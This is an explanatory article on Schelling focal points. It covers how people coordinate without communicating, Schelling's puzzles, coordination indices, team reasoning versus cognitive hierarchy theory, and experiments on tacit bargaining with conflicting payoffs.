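# Schelling points: how people coordinate without communicating

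## What a focal point is and what Schelling's puzzles showed

A focal point, or Schelling point, is an option that people choose because each expects the others to see it as the obvious choice. The idea belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. The American economist Thomas Schelling introduced it in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) to explain how people who cannot talk to one another still manage to match their choices. In his best-known example, two people have to meet somewhere in New York City on a given day, with no plan and no way to reach each other. Each knows that the other is in the same position. Although New York has thousands of places to wait, more than half of the people Schelling asked chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and almost all chose noon.

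### What the payoffs leave open

The New York meeting is a *coordination game*, in which the players gain by matching their choices and can match in several ways. In a smaller version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), two friends want to have dinner together at either Luigi's or Fabio's and do not mind which. In the table, A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
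| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The standard tool for analysing such a table is the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Both friends going to Luigi's is a Nash equilibrium, because either one who switched alone to Fabio's would drop from 1 to 0. Both going to Fabio's is another, for the same reason. The concept therefore rules out the two outcomes in which the friends miss each other, but it doesn't favour either restaurant. Swapping the restaurants' names leaves the numbers unchanged, so any argument from the numbers for Luigi's is an equally good argument for Fabio's.

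This is a *pure coordination game*, one in which every match gives every player the same payoff. The options differ only in their *labels*, the names, pictures or positions by which players recognise them, and these do not affect payoffs. Players who ignore the labels can only pick at random. They will meet half the time with two restaurants, one time in sixteen with sixteen, and hardly ever in a city the size of New York.

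Game theorists of the 1950s usually worked from the payoff table alone and ignored the labels. Schelling thought this was a mistake about rationality as well as behaviour. A theory that tells people how to play has to do at least as well as people do without it. People who use labels win these games much more often than they would by chance, so they should use them. He gave the example of one person naming a card from a pack and another trying to guess it. If the first wants to keep the card secret, the best method is to pick at random, which holds the guesser to one chance in 52. If both win when the guess is right, picking at random is the worst method, because it ignores anything that might help the guesser.

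### The regress of expectations

Ordinary prediction does not get the players much further. Schelling describes a man who has lost his wife in a department store. He wants to go where she will go, but she will go where she predicts he will go, which depends on where she thinks he predicts she will go, and so on without end. She will go to the main entrance if she expects him there, and she will expect him there if she thinks he expects her there. The same reasoning applies equally well to the shoe department, so it does not tell him which place to choose.

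The philosopher David Lewis worked through the regress in *Convention* (1969). Suppose the husband believes that his wife expects him at the main entrance, that she wants to be wherever he is, and that she acts sensibly on her beliefs. He can then conclude that she will go to the main entrance and that he should too. If he instead believes that she expects him to expect her there, he can reach the same conclusion with one more step. An expectation at any level can therefore give a person a reason to act, provided the person also holds the supporting beliefs about what people want and how sensibly they act. Lewis thought people rarely hold expectations above about the fourth order. Because this reasoning only derives one expectation from another, it cannot produce the first one.

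Schelling argued that players coordinate by finding a clue in the situation that both recognise, and that each can tell the other will recognise. The clue need not be good by any outside standard. Schelling wrote that "any key that is mutually recognized as the key becomes the key". It may come from analogy, precedent, symmetry, geometry, an accident of layout, or what the players know about each other. Finding it takes imagination at least as much as logic, and Schelling suspected that poets might be better at it than logicians. Logic tends to help only after imagination has picked out a clue to reason from.

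### The puzzles and their results

To see whether people could really do this, Schelling gave a set of puzzles to what he called an "unscientific sample of respondents". In each of them, people succeed only by choosing what the others choose, and nobody may communicate. (He also tried puzzles in which the players want different outcomes.)

| Puzzle | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Name heads or tails | 36 heads, 6 tails |
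| Circle one of six numbers printed in a row | 37 of 41 circled one of the first three: 7, 100 or 13, with 7 just ahead of 100 |
| Check one square in a four-by-four grid | 24 of 41 checked the upper left corner; all but 3 of the rest chose squares on the same diagonal |
| Choose a place and a time to meet in New York | More than half chose the Grand Central information booth; almost all chose noon |
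| Write any positive number | Two-fifths wrote 1 |
| Name a sum of money, which everyone receives if all name the same | 12 of 41 named $1,000,000; all but 3 named a power of ten |
| Split $100 into piles A and B exactly as a partner does | 36 of 41 split it $50 and $50 |
| Vote with the majority on a second ballot, after a first ballot of Robinson 29, Jones 28, Smith 19, Brown 15, White 9 | 20 of 22 voted for Robinson |
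| Find another parachutist, using a map that both carry | 7 of 8 went to the bridge |

The ballot puzzle shows that a slight clue can be enough for people to coordinate. The voters don't care who wins, and Robinson leads by only one vote, yet that lead was enough for nearly everyone to choose him. Schelling then tied Jones and Robinson at 28 votes each to show how hard a tie makes coordination, but 16 of 18 respondents voted for Jones, apparently because he came earlier on the list.

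In the puzzle with the row of numbers, nine in ten respondents chose one of the same three, but that wasn't enough for most pairs to coordinate. The numbers 7 and 100 drew almost equal support, so two respondents picked at random would have chosen different numbers more often than the same one.

Schelling's groups were small, and he did not choose them to represent a wider population. He noted that the New York answer might reflect where his respondents lived, in New Haven, Connecticut. Decades later he explained the answer more fully in an interview with Steelman (2005), *Thomas Schelling*. Many of the respondents were Yale students in the 1950s, when most students in New England attended either men's or women's colleges. Couples often met in New York, where their trains all came into Grand Central, and they usually waited under the clock at the information desk. When Schelling tried the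 question on later students, they almost never gave that answer. The general finding that people can coordinate has held up better than this particular answer. Experimenters have widely replicated the early results since 1994, according to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*.

### Measuring coordination

Counting votes for the favourite option is a rough measure, because it ignores how the remaining votes fall and how many options there were. Experimenters now use a *coordination index*, the chance that two people drawn at random from the group chose the same option. If *n* people took part and *m* of them chose a given option, that option contributes *m*(*m* − 1) matching pairs out of *n*(*n* − 1), counting each pair in both orders. Adding up the options gives the index. For heads and tails it is

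(36 × 35 + 6 × 5) / (42 × 41) = 1,290 / 1,722 ≈ 0.75.

Two people choosing at random between heads and tails would match with probability 0.5. Dividing the first figure by 0.5 gives the *normalised coordination index* (NCI), here about 1.5. An NCI of 1 means that choices were no more concentrated than chance would make them, and the index rises as choices become more concentrated. Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) use the same measure in *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*.

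Normalising matters when puzzles differ in size. In the grid of sixteen squares, the 24 people who chose the upper left corner are enough on their own to bring the index to 0.34, well below the figure for heads and tails. However, random choice among sixteen squares would produce a match only 6.25 per cent of the time, so the NCI is at least 5.4. Respondents matched less often on the grid than on heads and tails, but the labels helped them much more relative to chance. With two options, the NCI cannot go above 2.

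### Prominence and uniqueness

Most of the clues that worked were prominent, meaning they caught the eye or came first to mind. Schelling held that a clue must also be unique, and he tested this by redrawing the parachutists' map. People went to the crossroads when the map had many houses and one crossroads, but most went to the house when it had one house and many crossroads. On one map of the second kind, the eleven people who chose the house all met, while the four who chose crossroads each went to a different one.

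That is only fifteen people, but the logic does not depend on how many people took part. Even if a house is the most striking thing on a map, two people who both decide on "a house" have only one chance in three of meeting if the map shows three similar houses. Players who notice this have a reason to look for something that occurs only once, even if it is less striking. In the same way, the husband and wife cannot count on meeting at the lost-and-found counter if the store has several.

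People do not always follow that reasoning, as Gneezy and Rottenstreich found when they set prominence against uniqueness. Their players, students in San Diego, each received a set of cards, shuffled so that the order could not help, and won $5 for choosing the same card as a partner. When the cards named two obscure American presidents, James Buchanan and Franklin Pierce, and the Chinese city of Tianjin, 64 per cent chose Tianjin, the odd one out. When the presidents were Abraham Lincoln and George Washington, only 22 per cent chose Tianjin, and the rest divided almost evenly between the two men. When the better-known Shanghai replaced Tianjin beside Lincoln and Washington, choices spread across all three cards and the NCI fell to 0.98, no better than chance. Yet when the researchers paid other students to pick out the card that was different, 80 per cent picked Tianjin over Lincoln and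 Washington. A unique option can therefore be easy to spot and still fail to become focal if famous options draw people away from it.

### Why the clue depends on the players

Prominence depends on the time, the place and the people. Schelling gives the example of a group lost on a plain. If the area is circular, almost anyone might think of going to the centre. If its shape is irregular, only people who know some mathematics would think of its centre of gravity, and they should go there only if they believe their partners know mathematics too. Similarly, Grand Central was a good answer for two Yale students in 1955 but would be a poor one for most pairs of people today.

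The question had first occurred to Schelling on a drive across the United States with two college friends. In San Antonio one of them got out to buy food, a police officer made Schelling move the car, and they took some time to find each other again. The three then spent an afternoon working out, separately and in silence, where they would meet if they were separated in another city. That evening they compared notes and found that they had all chosen the main post office. Every city had exactly one, any police officer could direct them to it, and public transport went there. But Schelling told Steelman that the town hall and the main police station also met those criteria. The friends settled on the post office because each had left his mother a list of cities where he would look for mail, and mail for travellers went to the main post office. A stranger with the same map and criteria would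 have had no reason to prefer it to the town hall or the police station.

Players at the other extreme share almost nothing, but their clue still has to come from something they have in common. In a footnote, Schelling cites a 1959 proposal by Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison about where on the radio dial to listen for signals from other civilisations. They took their clue from physics and suggested 1,420 megacycles, the frequency at which neutral hydrogen emits, because every observer in the universe must know of it.

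### What a focal point is not

A focal point gives people the expectations they need to coordinate when they haven't communicated. Agreement produces the same kind of expectations, and Lewis regarded it as one especially effective way of doing so. If two acquaintances run into each other today and arrange to meet tomorrow, each has heard the other's intention, and neither needs a clue. Phrases such as "tacit agreement" make the two easy to confuse, and Lewis thought people use them because explicit agreement is so familiar.

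Drivers in the United States expect one another to keep right because they have seen it many times. Lewis analysed a convention like this as a solution to a recurring coordination problem that sustains itself because nobody gains by departing from it while others conform. By contrast, Schelling's parachutists can coordinate on the bridge even though they have never been in their position before. But precedent can also make an option stand out, as Lewis recognised. For example, people who found each other at a certain corner yesterday may well both go back there today. The precedent does not even have to be real. If one friend has told another a story about people who lost each other in the subway and met again at Charles Street, and the two then lose each other in the same way, Charles Street may occur to both.

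The focal point also doesn't have to be the best outcome. Schelling imagines a game in which two players each choose one of four options with no useful labels. If they choose the same option, they win 10 each on three of the options and 9 each on the fourth. If they choose differently, they win nothing. Players who both aim for a 10 can't tell which 10 to choose, so they match one time in three and win about 3.3 each on average. The 9 is the worst of the four matches, but it is the only one players can single out, so Schelling argued that they have good reason to choose it. In Lewis's phrase, the option that stands out could even be "uniquely bad". A higher payoff can also make an option stand out. If there are only two possible matches, and one pays 9 and the other 10, the extra dollar adds little to the players' winnings but greatly helps them choose the same option.

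Finally, people sometimes confuse a focal point with a popular favourite. Schelling reported that people who are just picking a number tend to choose 3, 7, 13, 100 or 1. When he asked them to pick the number that others would pick, with everyone trying to do the same, the most common answer was 1. Favourites don't help players match because there are too many of them, and a player who picks 7 can't be sure that a partner hasn't picked 3. A player who instead looks for the positive whole number most clearly unlike the rest may notice that 1 is the smallest and that there is no largest.

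## Why people converge: guessing what others would pick, or reasoning as a team

When Schelling asked people to name a number, their answers spread over several favourites, but people who were trying to match each other settled more often on 1. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) tested this contrast by having one group answer questions however they liked and another group try to give the same answers as each other. If the second group only repeated the first group's favourites, matching would need no special explanation.

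Later experimenters added a third task, in which people win money for guessing what somebody else picked. Gneezy and Rottenstreich used all three tasks with photographs of four unknown people, three women and a man. The first two columns come from 98 students who picked and then guessed, and the last comes from 75 others.

| Photograph | Just picking | Guessing another's pick | Trying to match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
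| The man | 19% | 33% | 57% |
| Most popular woman | 47% | 41% | 23% |
| Second woman | 20% | 19% | 8% |
| Third woman | 13% | 7% | 12% |

Among the photographs of three women and one man, the most popular woman has the highest *primary salience*, which is how often people choose an option when they are just picking. She also has the highest *secondary salience*, which is how often people expect others to just pick an option. Yet most players who wanted to match chose the man. He has *Schelling salience*, which means he is singled out by the rule that would match players best if they all followed it. Players who follow the rule "choose the man" all choose the same photograph, but those who follow "choose a woman" still have three to choose from.

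The difference shows up in the reasons people give for their choices. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) treats "first thing that came to mind" as a sign of primary salience, "obvious for others" as a sign of secondary salience, and words such as "unique" or "largest" as signs of Schelling salience.

### Guessing what others would pick

Lewis's explanation in *Convention* needs only primary and secondary salience. When people have no stronger reason for choosing anything, they may tend to pick the option that stands out. Others may expect this and choose the same option to match them, and still others may anticipate that expectation. The tendency to pick what stands out gives people a basis for the first expectation, which reasoning about "what does she think I think" could never provide by itself.

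*Cognitive hierarchy theory* models this reasoning in levels. Level-0 players choose without considering what others will do, and each player above level 0 makes the best response to a mixture of all the levels below. In the related *level-k theory*, each player above level 0 responds only to the level immediately below. Modellers often assume that few or no people are really at level 0, but that the others reason as if some were.

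Suppose that level-0 players choose among the four photographs in the proportions of the first column. A level-1 player who knows this will choose the most popular woman, because she gives a 47 per cent chance of matching and none of the others gives more than 20. Players at level 2 and above will choose her too. A modest preference among level-0 players therefore becomes a unanimous choice at every higher level. This explains how a group can match much more often than its members' own tastes would suggest, even if nobody cares about the group or reasons in an unusual way.

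It predicts the wrong choice for these photographs, though. Even the guesses favoured the woman, so players responding to pickers or to guessers should mostly have chosen her. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, point to a similar difficulty with pictures of faces. A label with uniquely negative associations often works well as a focal point, even though people who are just picking would probably favour a smiling face over a sad one.

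A defender of the theory could reply that level-0 players are drawn to the odd one out. But Faillo and colleagues mention that models with this assumption did badly when researchers applied them to other kinds of game. The reply also risks making the theory empty, because if level-0 players can have any habit that fits the data, the theory can "explain" any focal point.

### Reasoning as a team

The rival explanation starts from a game that looks too easy to need explaining. In a *Hi-Lo game*, some matches pay both players more than others. *Testing team reasoning* (2022) gives this version:

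| | B chooses Hi | B chooses Lo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A chooses Hi | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A chooses Lo | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Almost everyone chooses Hi in games like this, but the rule "do what is best given the other's choice" doesn't require them to. If B chooses Lo, A's best choice is Lo, so both choosing Lo is a Nash equilibrium, just as both choosing Hi is. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B choosing Hi. A's expected payoff is 2*p* from Hi and 1 − *p* from Lo, so A should choose Hi only if *p* is greater than one-third. A can't simply assume that B, being sensible, will choose Hi, because B has a reason to choose Hi only if B expects A to.

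Cognitive hierarchy theory can solve this problem. Level-0 players have no labels to guide them, so they choose at random. For a level-1 player, *p* is therefore one-half, which makes Hi the better choice, and higher-level players choose Hi too. This is the right answer, but it seems an odd explanation of why Hi is sensible, because it depends on imagining a partner who chooses without thinking.

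Robert Sugden, in papers from 1993 and 1995, and Michael Bacharach, in work published in 1999 and 2006, developed a different answer called *team reasoning*. (David Hodgson and Donald Regan had used the idea earlier to formalise rule utilitarianism.) A team reasoner starts by asking "what should we do?" rather than "what should I do, given what you will do?" The player compares whole combinations of choices, finds the one that is best for the players together, and then does their own part of it. In the Hi-Lo game, the combinations are worth 2, 1 or nothing to each player. The best is for both to choose Hi, so A chooses Hi without starting from a prediction about B.

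The same reasoning applies to the four photographs if the players compare rules. If both follow "choose the man", they match every time. If both follow "choose a woman", they match one time in three, and if both choose any photograph at random, one time in four. Every match has the same payoff, but some rules produce matches more often than others, so choosing between rules is a Hi-Lo game. This is how Sugden and Bacharach explained focal points in pure coordination games.

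Team reasoning is harder to apply to heads and tails. "Both choose heads" and "both choose tails" each guarantee a match, so the team needs another way to choose between them. It could adopt the rule "choose the one that people would name first". The two theories then recommend the same side of the coin for different reasons, which is why so much of the evidence from pure coordination games fits both.

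### Whether ideal players would ignore the labels

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) set out what ideally rational players would do when a game has several equilibria. Under their principle of *payoff dominance*, such players reject an equilibrium if another is better for everyone, so both choose Hi in the Hi-Lo game. Harsanyi and Selten treated options that differ only in their names as interchangeable, and held that ideal players would choose each with equal probability. Ideal players would therefore match on heads or tails only half the time, less often than Schelling's respondents did.

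This view assumes that players have no shared language for identifying options except the mathematics of the payoff table, which Faillo and colleagues explain is the usual assumption in pure game theory. If that were true, randomising would be the best the players could do. But two people who both see one man and three women, and know that the other sees them too, do have such a language. Leaving out the labels makes their game different and harder without making them more rational. With the labels restored, payoff dominance itself favours "choose the man" over choosing at random.

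This reply works only for labels that both players notice. Bacharach's *variable frame theory* also covers labels that one or both of them miss. A player's *frame* is the set of features they notice, and they can choose only by those features. Someone who doesn't notice colour can't choose a ball because it is red.

Take two red balls and three blue ones, where one of the blue balls has a faint scratch. Both players notice colour, and each has an independent probability *v* of noticing the scratch. "Choose a red" matches them half the time, which beats "choose a blue" at one-third. The scratched ball is unique, so it would match them every time if they could both be sure of seeing it. Consider the plan "choose the scratched ball if you notice it, and otherwise a red":

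- Both notice the scratch with probability *v*², and they match for certain.
- Neither notices it with probability (1 − *v*)², and they match half the time.
- If only one notices it, one chooses a blue ball and the other a red, so they never match.

Under this plan, the players therefore match with probability *v*² + (1 − *v*)²/2. This exceeds one-half only if 3*v*² > 2*v*, that is, if *v* > 2/3. At *v* = 0.9 they match about 82 per cent of the time, but at *v* = 0.6 they match only 44 per cent of the time and would do better to ignore the scratch.

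The threshold of 2/3 applies to two players who could settle on a plan before either looks at the balls. In Bacharach's models, the players who notice more choose what is best for people like themselves, taking the behaviour of those who notice less as given, and the threshold is lower. A player who has already seen the scratch will match with probability *v* if everyone who sees it chooses that ball, and with probability 1/2 if they all choose a red, so the scratched ball is better for that player when *v* exceeds 1/2. When *v* is between 1/2 and 2/3, players who see the scratch gain by using it, but pairs as a whole match less often, because players who missed it choose red while partners who saw it choose the scratched blue ball.

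### Amsterdam and Nottingham

Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tried to separate the two explanations in *Explaining focal points* (2010), with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Some participants just picked an option, some guessed what others had picked, and some tried to match each other's choices. If people match by responding to what they think others would pick, those trying to match should choose much as the guessers do. If they reason as a team, they should be able to match on options that the guessers neglect.

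People in the two cities matched in different ways. One Amsterdam list was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, where only Mannheim is not a capital. Only 17 per cent guessed that another person had picked Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when they wanted to match. In a Nottingham list, Calais was the only city that was not a capital, alongside Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, but 51 per cent guessed that another person had picked Paris and 61 per cent chose Paris when they wanted to match. The Amsterdam results therefore support team reasoning, while the Nottingham results support cognitive hierarchy theory.

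The experiments also included Hi-Lo games for which the theories predict different choices. A typical one had five options, whose labels gave players no easy way to single one out. A match on any of four options paid each player 10, and a match on the fifth paid 9. A level-1 player assumes their partner picks at random, so each 10 has an expected payoff of 10/5 = 2 and the 9 has an expected payoff of 9/5 = 1.8. The player therefore chooses a 10, and so does every player at a higher level. Team reasoners choose the 9, as Schelling recommended in his similar game, because it is the only option they can both single out.

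Large majorities in Amsterdam chose the 9. In Nottingham people chose all the options about equally often, which neither theory predicts. Both groups played the number games mixed in with the label games, and Bardsley and colleagues suspected that the label games had influenced these choices. In the Amsterdam label games, picking the odd one out worked repeatedly, and the 9 is the odd one out among the 10s. The Nottingham label games gave people less practice at this. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. And because the two cities had different labels, the experiments can't show whether Dutch and English students reason differently.

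Bardsley and colleagues concluded optimistically that most people in each city had found the method that suited their questions. In *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017) also found that people changed their method to fit the question. Asked to match on one of five listed car makers, players most often chose Ferrari, which stands out from Ford, Mercedes, BMW and Honda. When they could name any car maker, the most common answer was Ford, a more typical one.

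Gneezy and Rottenstreich are less convinced by variable frame theory. When the three women in the photographs were film stars and the man was unknown, only 25 per cent of players chose him, although 75 per cent could identify him when asked to find the one who was different. The theory does not fit this result well. Even if players often think of "choose a famous one" but not of "choose one who isn't famous", as Bacharach assumed, "choose the man" is still the best rule available, and most players did not use it.

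Players did not learn to use it with practice either. In another of their experiments, students played seven rounds with changing partners, and after each round they saw how everyone in their session had chosen. One group chose from the same three actors every time: Jennifer Lawrence, Scarlett Johansson and Adam Driver. The median match rate across sessions rose from 37 to 85 per cent, but the share choosing Driver fell from 22 to 13 per cent. Players had moved to whichever name was ahead. Another group saw a new set of three in each round and never improved, so they had not learned a rule they could apply to new sets.

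### When players choose the odd one out

The number games gave different results in the two cities, so Faillo and colleagues varied the payoffs systematically. They had 126 students at the University of Trento play eighteen games without feedback. Each game showed three circles. If both players clicked the same circle, they received the euros written on it. Otherwise they got nothing. Each pair of figures in the table lists one player's payoff, then the other's.

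| First circle | Second circle | Third circle | Chose the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 10 | 10, 10 | 9, 9 | 13.5% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 7 | 1.6% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 8, 8 | 43.7% |
| 10, 9 | 9, 10 | 9, 9 | 69.0% |
| 11, 9 | 9, 11 | 10, 10 | 88.9% |

Team reasoning recommends the third circle in every row, because it is the only one that the players can single out. The display called the players only "you" and "the other", so "the circle that gives me 10" was a different circle for each of them. Level-k theory predicts that nobody above level 0 will choose the third circle in any row. Each theory is badly wrong in at least one game. Across all eighteen games, choices departed from chance in the direction that team reasoning predicts in eleven games and in the direction that level-k theory predicts in twelve. Both theories were wrong about two games.

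Players chose the unique option much more often if it paid them both the same amount, and much less often if either alternative would have paid both of them more. Changing the third circle's payoffs from 8 and 7 to 8 and 8 alone raised its share of choices from 1.6 to 43.7 per cent.

Both theories are hard to rescue by adjusting them. Only nine of the 126 students favoured particular screen positions to a statistically significant degree, and the preferences that did exist would hardly have helped anyone match, so players who avoided the 9 in the first row were probably not hoping to match on a 10 by its position. Level-k reasoning combined with a dislike of inequality could lead players to choose the third circle in the fourth row, but only if at least one of the two preferred 9 each to getting 10 while the other got 9. That player would be giving up a euro just to avoid being ahead.

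A more promising idea is that some team reasoners are naive. They see that 10 each is the best result and overlook the problem of telling the 10s apart. A sophisticated partner who expects this will also avoid the 9, since choosing it alone is useless. Faillo and colleagues think a mix of naive and sophisticated players could reproduce the main patterns in their data. This mix would not explain why focal points weaken when the players' interests conflict.

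Most of the students behaved like team reasoners in some games and like guessers in others, although a small group, less than a tenth of them, may have been team reasoners throughout. Faillo and colleagues conclude that no single theory is likely to cover all coordination games, and that researchers still need to explain which games prompt which kind of reasoning.

Other tests have favoured team reasoning. In *Focal Points Revisited* (2017), Bardsley and Ule used games in which players would miss the best match if they chose the best response to a partner who picks at random. In an invented example of such a game, both players get 10 if both choose A, 9 if both choose B, 7 if both choose C, 8 if one chooses B and the other C, and nothing if only one chooses A. Against a random partner, A yields 3.3 on average and B yields 5.7, so level-1 players choose B and higher-level players do too, while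 team reasoners choose A. Bardsley and Ule's results did not fit the theory that people respond to random choice. In *Novel evidence of team reasoning in spatially-framed experimental bargaining games* (2025), Isoni, Sugden and colleagues had players claim discs laid out on a table. Players were more likely to claim nearby discs than distant ones, as team reasoning predicts.

### Whether team reasoning assumes what it should explain

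A sceptic can object that team reasoning is circular, because it explains why separate people act together by assuming that they already think of themselves as "we".

Part of the objection confuses cooperating with coordinating. Team reasoners in a pure coordination game need no extra goodwill, because each of them wants to match anyway and gives nothing up for the others. They do need to start from a different question, and doing so has consequences that researchers can test, such as choosing a 9 over a 10.

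It is harder to explain when people reason as a team. If the only evidence that players did so is that they matched, team reasoning explains nothing. Its supporters therefore say that people reason this way only when they identify with the group, and they have proposed conditions for this that don't depend on what people end up choosing. One is that some equilibrium is worse for everyone than another. Others are that nobody could gain by departing from the team's best plan, or that the players' payoffs rise and fall together. *Testing team reasoning* also reports a link between how strongly people identify with a group and how well they coordinate, but the link doesn't show which causes the other.

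These conditions are not yet enough to predict when people will reason as a team. In the Trento games, nobody could gain by abandoning the team's best plan, and the players' payoffs moved closely together, but the share of players who made the team's best choice still ranged from 1.6 to 97.6 per cent. Team reasoning is not a circular explanation, but it is incomplete until someone can make that prediction. Cognitive hierarchy theory has a similar gap at its lowest level, where it needs an independent account of what people do when they are just picking.

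## When the players prefer different outcomes

In most of the games so far, every match suited both players equally. Now suppose that Schelling's two parachutists dislike walking. Each would rather meet near their own landing spot, but if a single house is the only thing that stands out on the map, both will go there, and whoever landed nearer gets the shorter walk. Schelling used the term *tacit bargaining* for cases like this, where people who prefer different outcomes settle on one without communicating.

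Schelling thought focal points would still work. He assumed that matching at all matters more to both sides than getting the match they like best, and argued that when they can't talk, they can match only on an option that stands out to both. He concluded that the side that does worse at that option will accept it, writing that "beggars cannot be choosers about the source of their signal." The parachutist with the longer walk may think the house unfair, but has no way to suggest anywhere else.

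By the same reasoning, a player can gain from knowing less. In one version of the map puzzle, A knew where B had landed, but B did not know where A was. Most people in B's role stayed where they were, and nearly everyone in A's role walked the whole way.

### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling tried several puzzles of this kind on his informal sample. In each, players who fail to coordinate lose money or, in the military puzzle, end up in a clash neither wants.

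| Puzzle | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Choose heads or tails. Matching on heads pays A $3 and B $2; matching on tails pays A $2 and B $3 | 16 of 22 A's and 15 of 22 B's chose heads |
| Three players, A, B and C, each write the three letters in order. If the lists agree, the player listed first gets $3, the second $2 and the third $1 | 9 of 12 A's, 10 of 12 B's and 14 of 16 C's wrote ABC |
| Pick one of five letters, after one player has proposed R, their own best letter | 5 of 8 proposers and 8 of 9 partners picked R |
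| Claim a share of $100. Both get nothing if the claims add up to more | 36 of 40 claimed $50 |
| Two commanders each draw the line their troops will occupy. They clash if the lines overlap or leave a gap | 28 drew their line along the river; the other 15 drew 14 different lines |
| Share a $25 tax between incomes of $100 and $150. Each pays the full $25 if their offers fall short | 7 of 10 on the lower income and 5 of 6 on the higher chose $10 and $15 |
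| The loser and the finder of $16 claim shares, after a mediator suggests $11 for the loser and $5 for the finder | All 15 followed the suggestion |

The tax puzzle has the same structure as the division of $100, because it amounts to charging each person $25 and letting them share a $25 refund if they can agree how. But mentioning the two incomes moved most people from equal shares to shares in proportion to income. When Schelling added family size, spending habits and other details, most people went back to equal shares. He thought the extra information had made the income figures stand out less. In the last puzzle, the loser had already offered a $2 reward and the finder had demanded half, so they were deadlocked. The mediator had no power over them, but the $11 and $5 division was the only other one that each could expect the other to think of.

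The heads-or-tails puzzle is simple enough to work through. If we pair one of Schelling's A's with one of his B's at random, both choose heads with probability 16/22 × 15/22 ≈ 0.496, and both choose tails with probability 6/22 × 7/22 ≈ 0.087. They therefore match about 58 per cent of the time. Their expected winnings are:

- A: (3 × 0.496) + (2 × 0.087) ≈ $1.66
- B: (2 × 0.496) + (3 × 0.087) ≈ $1.25

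Heads was B's best reply, even though B would also expect $1.25 if both players tossed a coin, because B can't make A toss one. Since 16 of 22 A's chose heads, a B who chose heads could expect 2 × 16/22 ≈ $1.45, while a B who chose tails could expect only 3 × 6/22 ≈ $0.82. The seven B's who chose tails for a chance at $3 pulled B's average down, so the focal point seems to have helped only A.

Suppose the focal option pays the disadvantaged player *S* and the other match pays them a larger amount, *L*. If the player thinks the partner will choose the focal option with probability *q*, accepting it is worth *qS* and holding out is worth (1 − *q*)*L*. Accepting is better when *q* is greater than *L*/(*L* + *S*). For prizes of $3 and $2, B must be more than 60 per cent confident that A will choose heads. Schelling's conclusion therefore depends on the disadvantaged player being confident enough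 about what the other will do, as well as on how badly both sides need a match.

Schelling's results suggest that conflict weakens coordination. The match rate fell from about 75 per cent when heads and tails paid both players the same to 58 per cent when the players preferred different outcomes.

### Small differences in payoff

Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich later found a much sharper fall in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). They had students play for money with an anonymous classmate. The instructions in their web appendix asked each student to choose X or Y. In the basic version, both students got $5 if they chose the same letter and nothing otherwise. In another version, matching on X paid $5 to Player 1 and $6 to Player 2, while matching on Y paid the reverse. Other versions replaced the $6 with $5.10 or $10. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* gives the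 results, with match rates calculated for two players drawn at random.

| Payoffs from a match | Chose X | Match rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $5 each | 76% | 64% |
| $5 and $5.10 | 52% | 38% |
| $5 and $6 | 48% | 46% |
| $5 and $10 | 48% | 47% |

A difference of ten cents brought the match rate well below the 50 per cent that tossing coins would produce. Schelling's premise that matching matters more than which match is made holds here, since failing to match loses a player about $5 and the better match adds only ten cents. With $5 and $5.10, the player who gets less at X should choose it if more than 50.5 per cent of partners will, compared with 50 per cent when the payoffs are equal. Even with $5 and $10, the threshold is only 67 per cent. If these players had still expected 76 per cent of their partners to choose X, as in the basic version, choosing X would have been their best reply every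 time, so the unequal payoffs seem to have changed what they expected.

Crawford and colleagues explain the results with a version of level-k theory in which level-0 players lean towards the option that pays them more and use labels only to break ties. Suppose, for illustration, that a level-0 player chooses that option 53 per cent of the time. When the payoffs are $5 and $5.10, a level-1 player who expects this should give way and choose the option the other player prefers, because a 53 per cent chance of $5 is worth more than a 47 per cent chance of $5.10. When the payoffs are $5 and $6, holding out for the $6 is worth more. Two level-1 players fail to coordinate in both cases, because both give way in the first and both hold out in the second.

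The students' choices followed this pattern. With the ten-cent difference, the players who stood to earn more from X chose it less often than the other players did. With larger differences, most players in both groups chose the option that would pay them more.

The same survey describes an experiment in which Melanie Parravano and Odile Poulsen divided all the payoffs by ten for some players and tripled them for others. Larger stakes led more people to choose the focal option when both players got the same payoff, but not when their interests conflicted. This is weaker evidence against Schelling than it seems, because tripling every payoff increases what players lose by failing to coordinate but also triples what each side can gain by holding out.

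### Claiming nearby objects

The label X is not very compelling, and choosing between two letters is not much like bargaining. In *Focal points in tacit bargaining problems*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2013) designed a game in which players separately claimed discs worth money. Each player had a base on a nine-by-nine grid, and the discs lay between the bases. If both players claimed the same disc, neither got anything. Otherwise, they kept what they had claimed. In some games, each player had one disc close to their base, which suggested that each should take the nearer one. In others, both discs were equally far from both bases.

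The table shows how much of the available money players could expect to win against randomly drawn partners. The last column applies the *L*/(*L* + *S*) rule to the player whose nearby disc is worth less.

| Values of the two discs | One disc near each base | Discs equally far from both | Confidence needed to accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 84.4% | 46.7% | 50% |
| 6 and 5 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 55% |
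| 8 and 3 | 51.4% | 45.7% | 73% |
| 10 and 1 | 36.9% | 35.0% | 91% |

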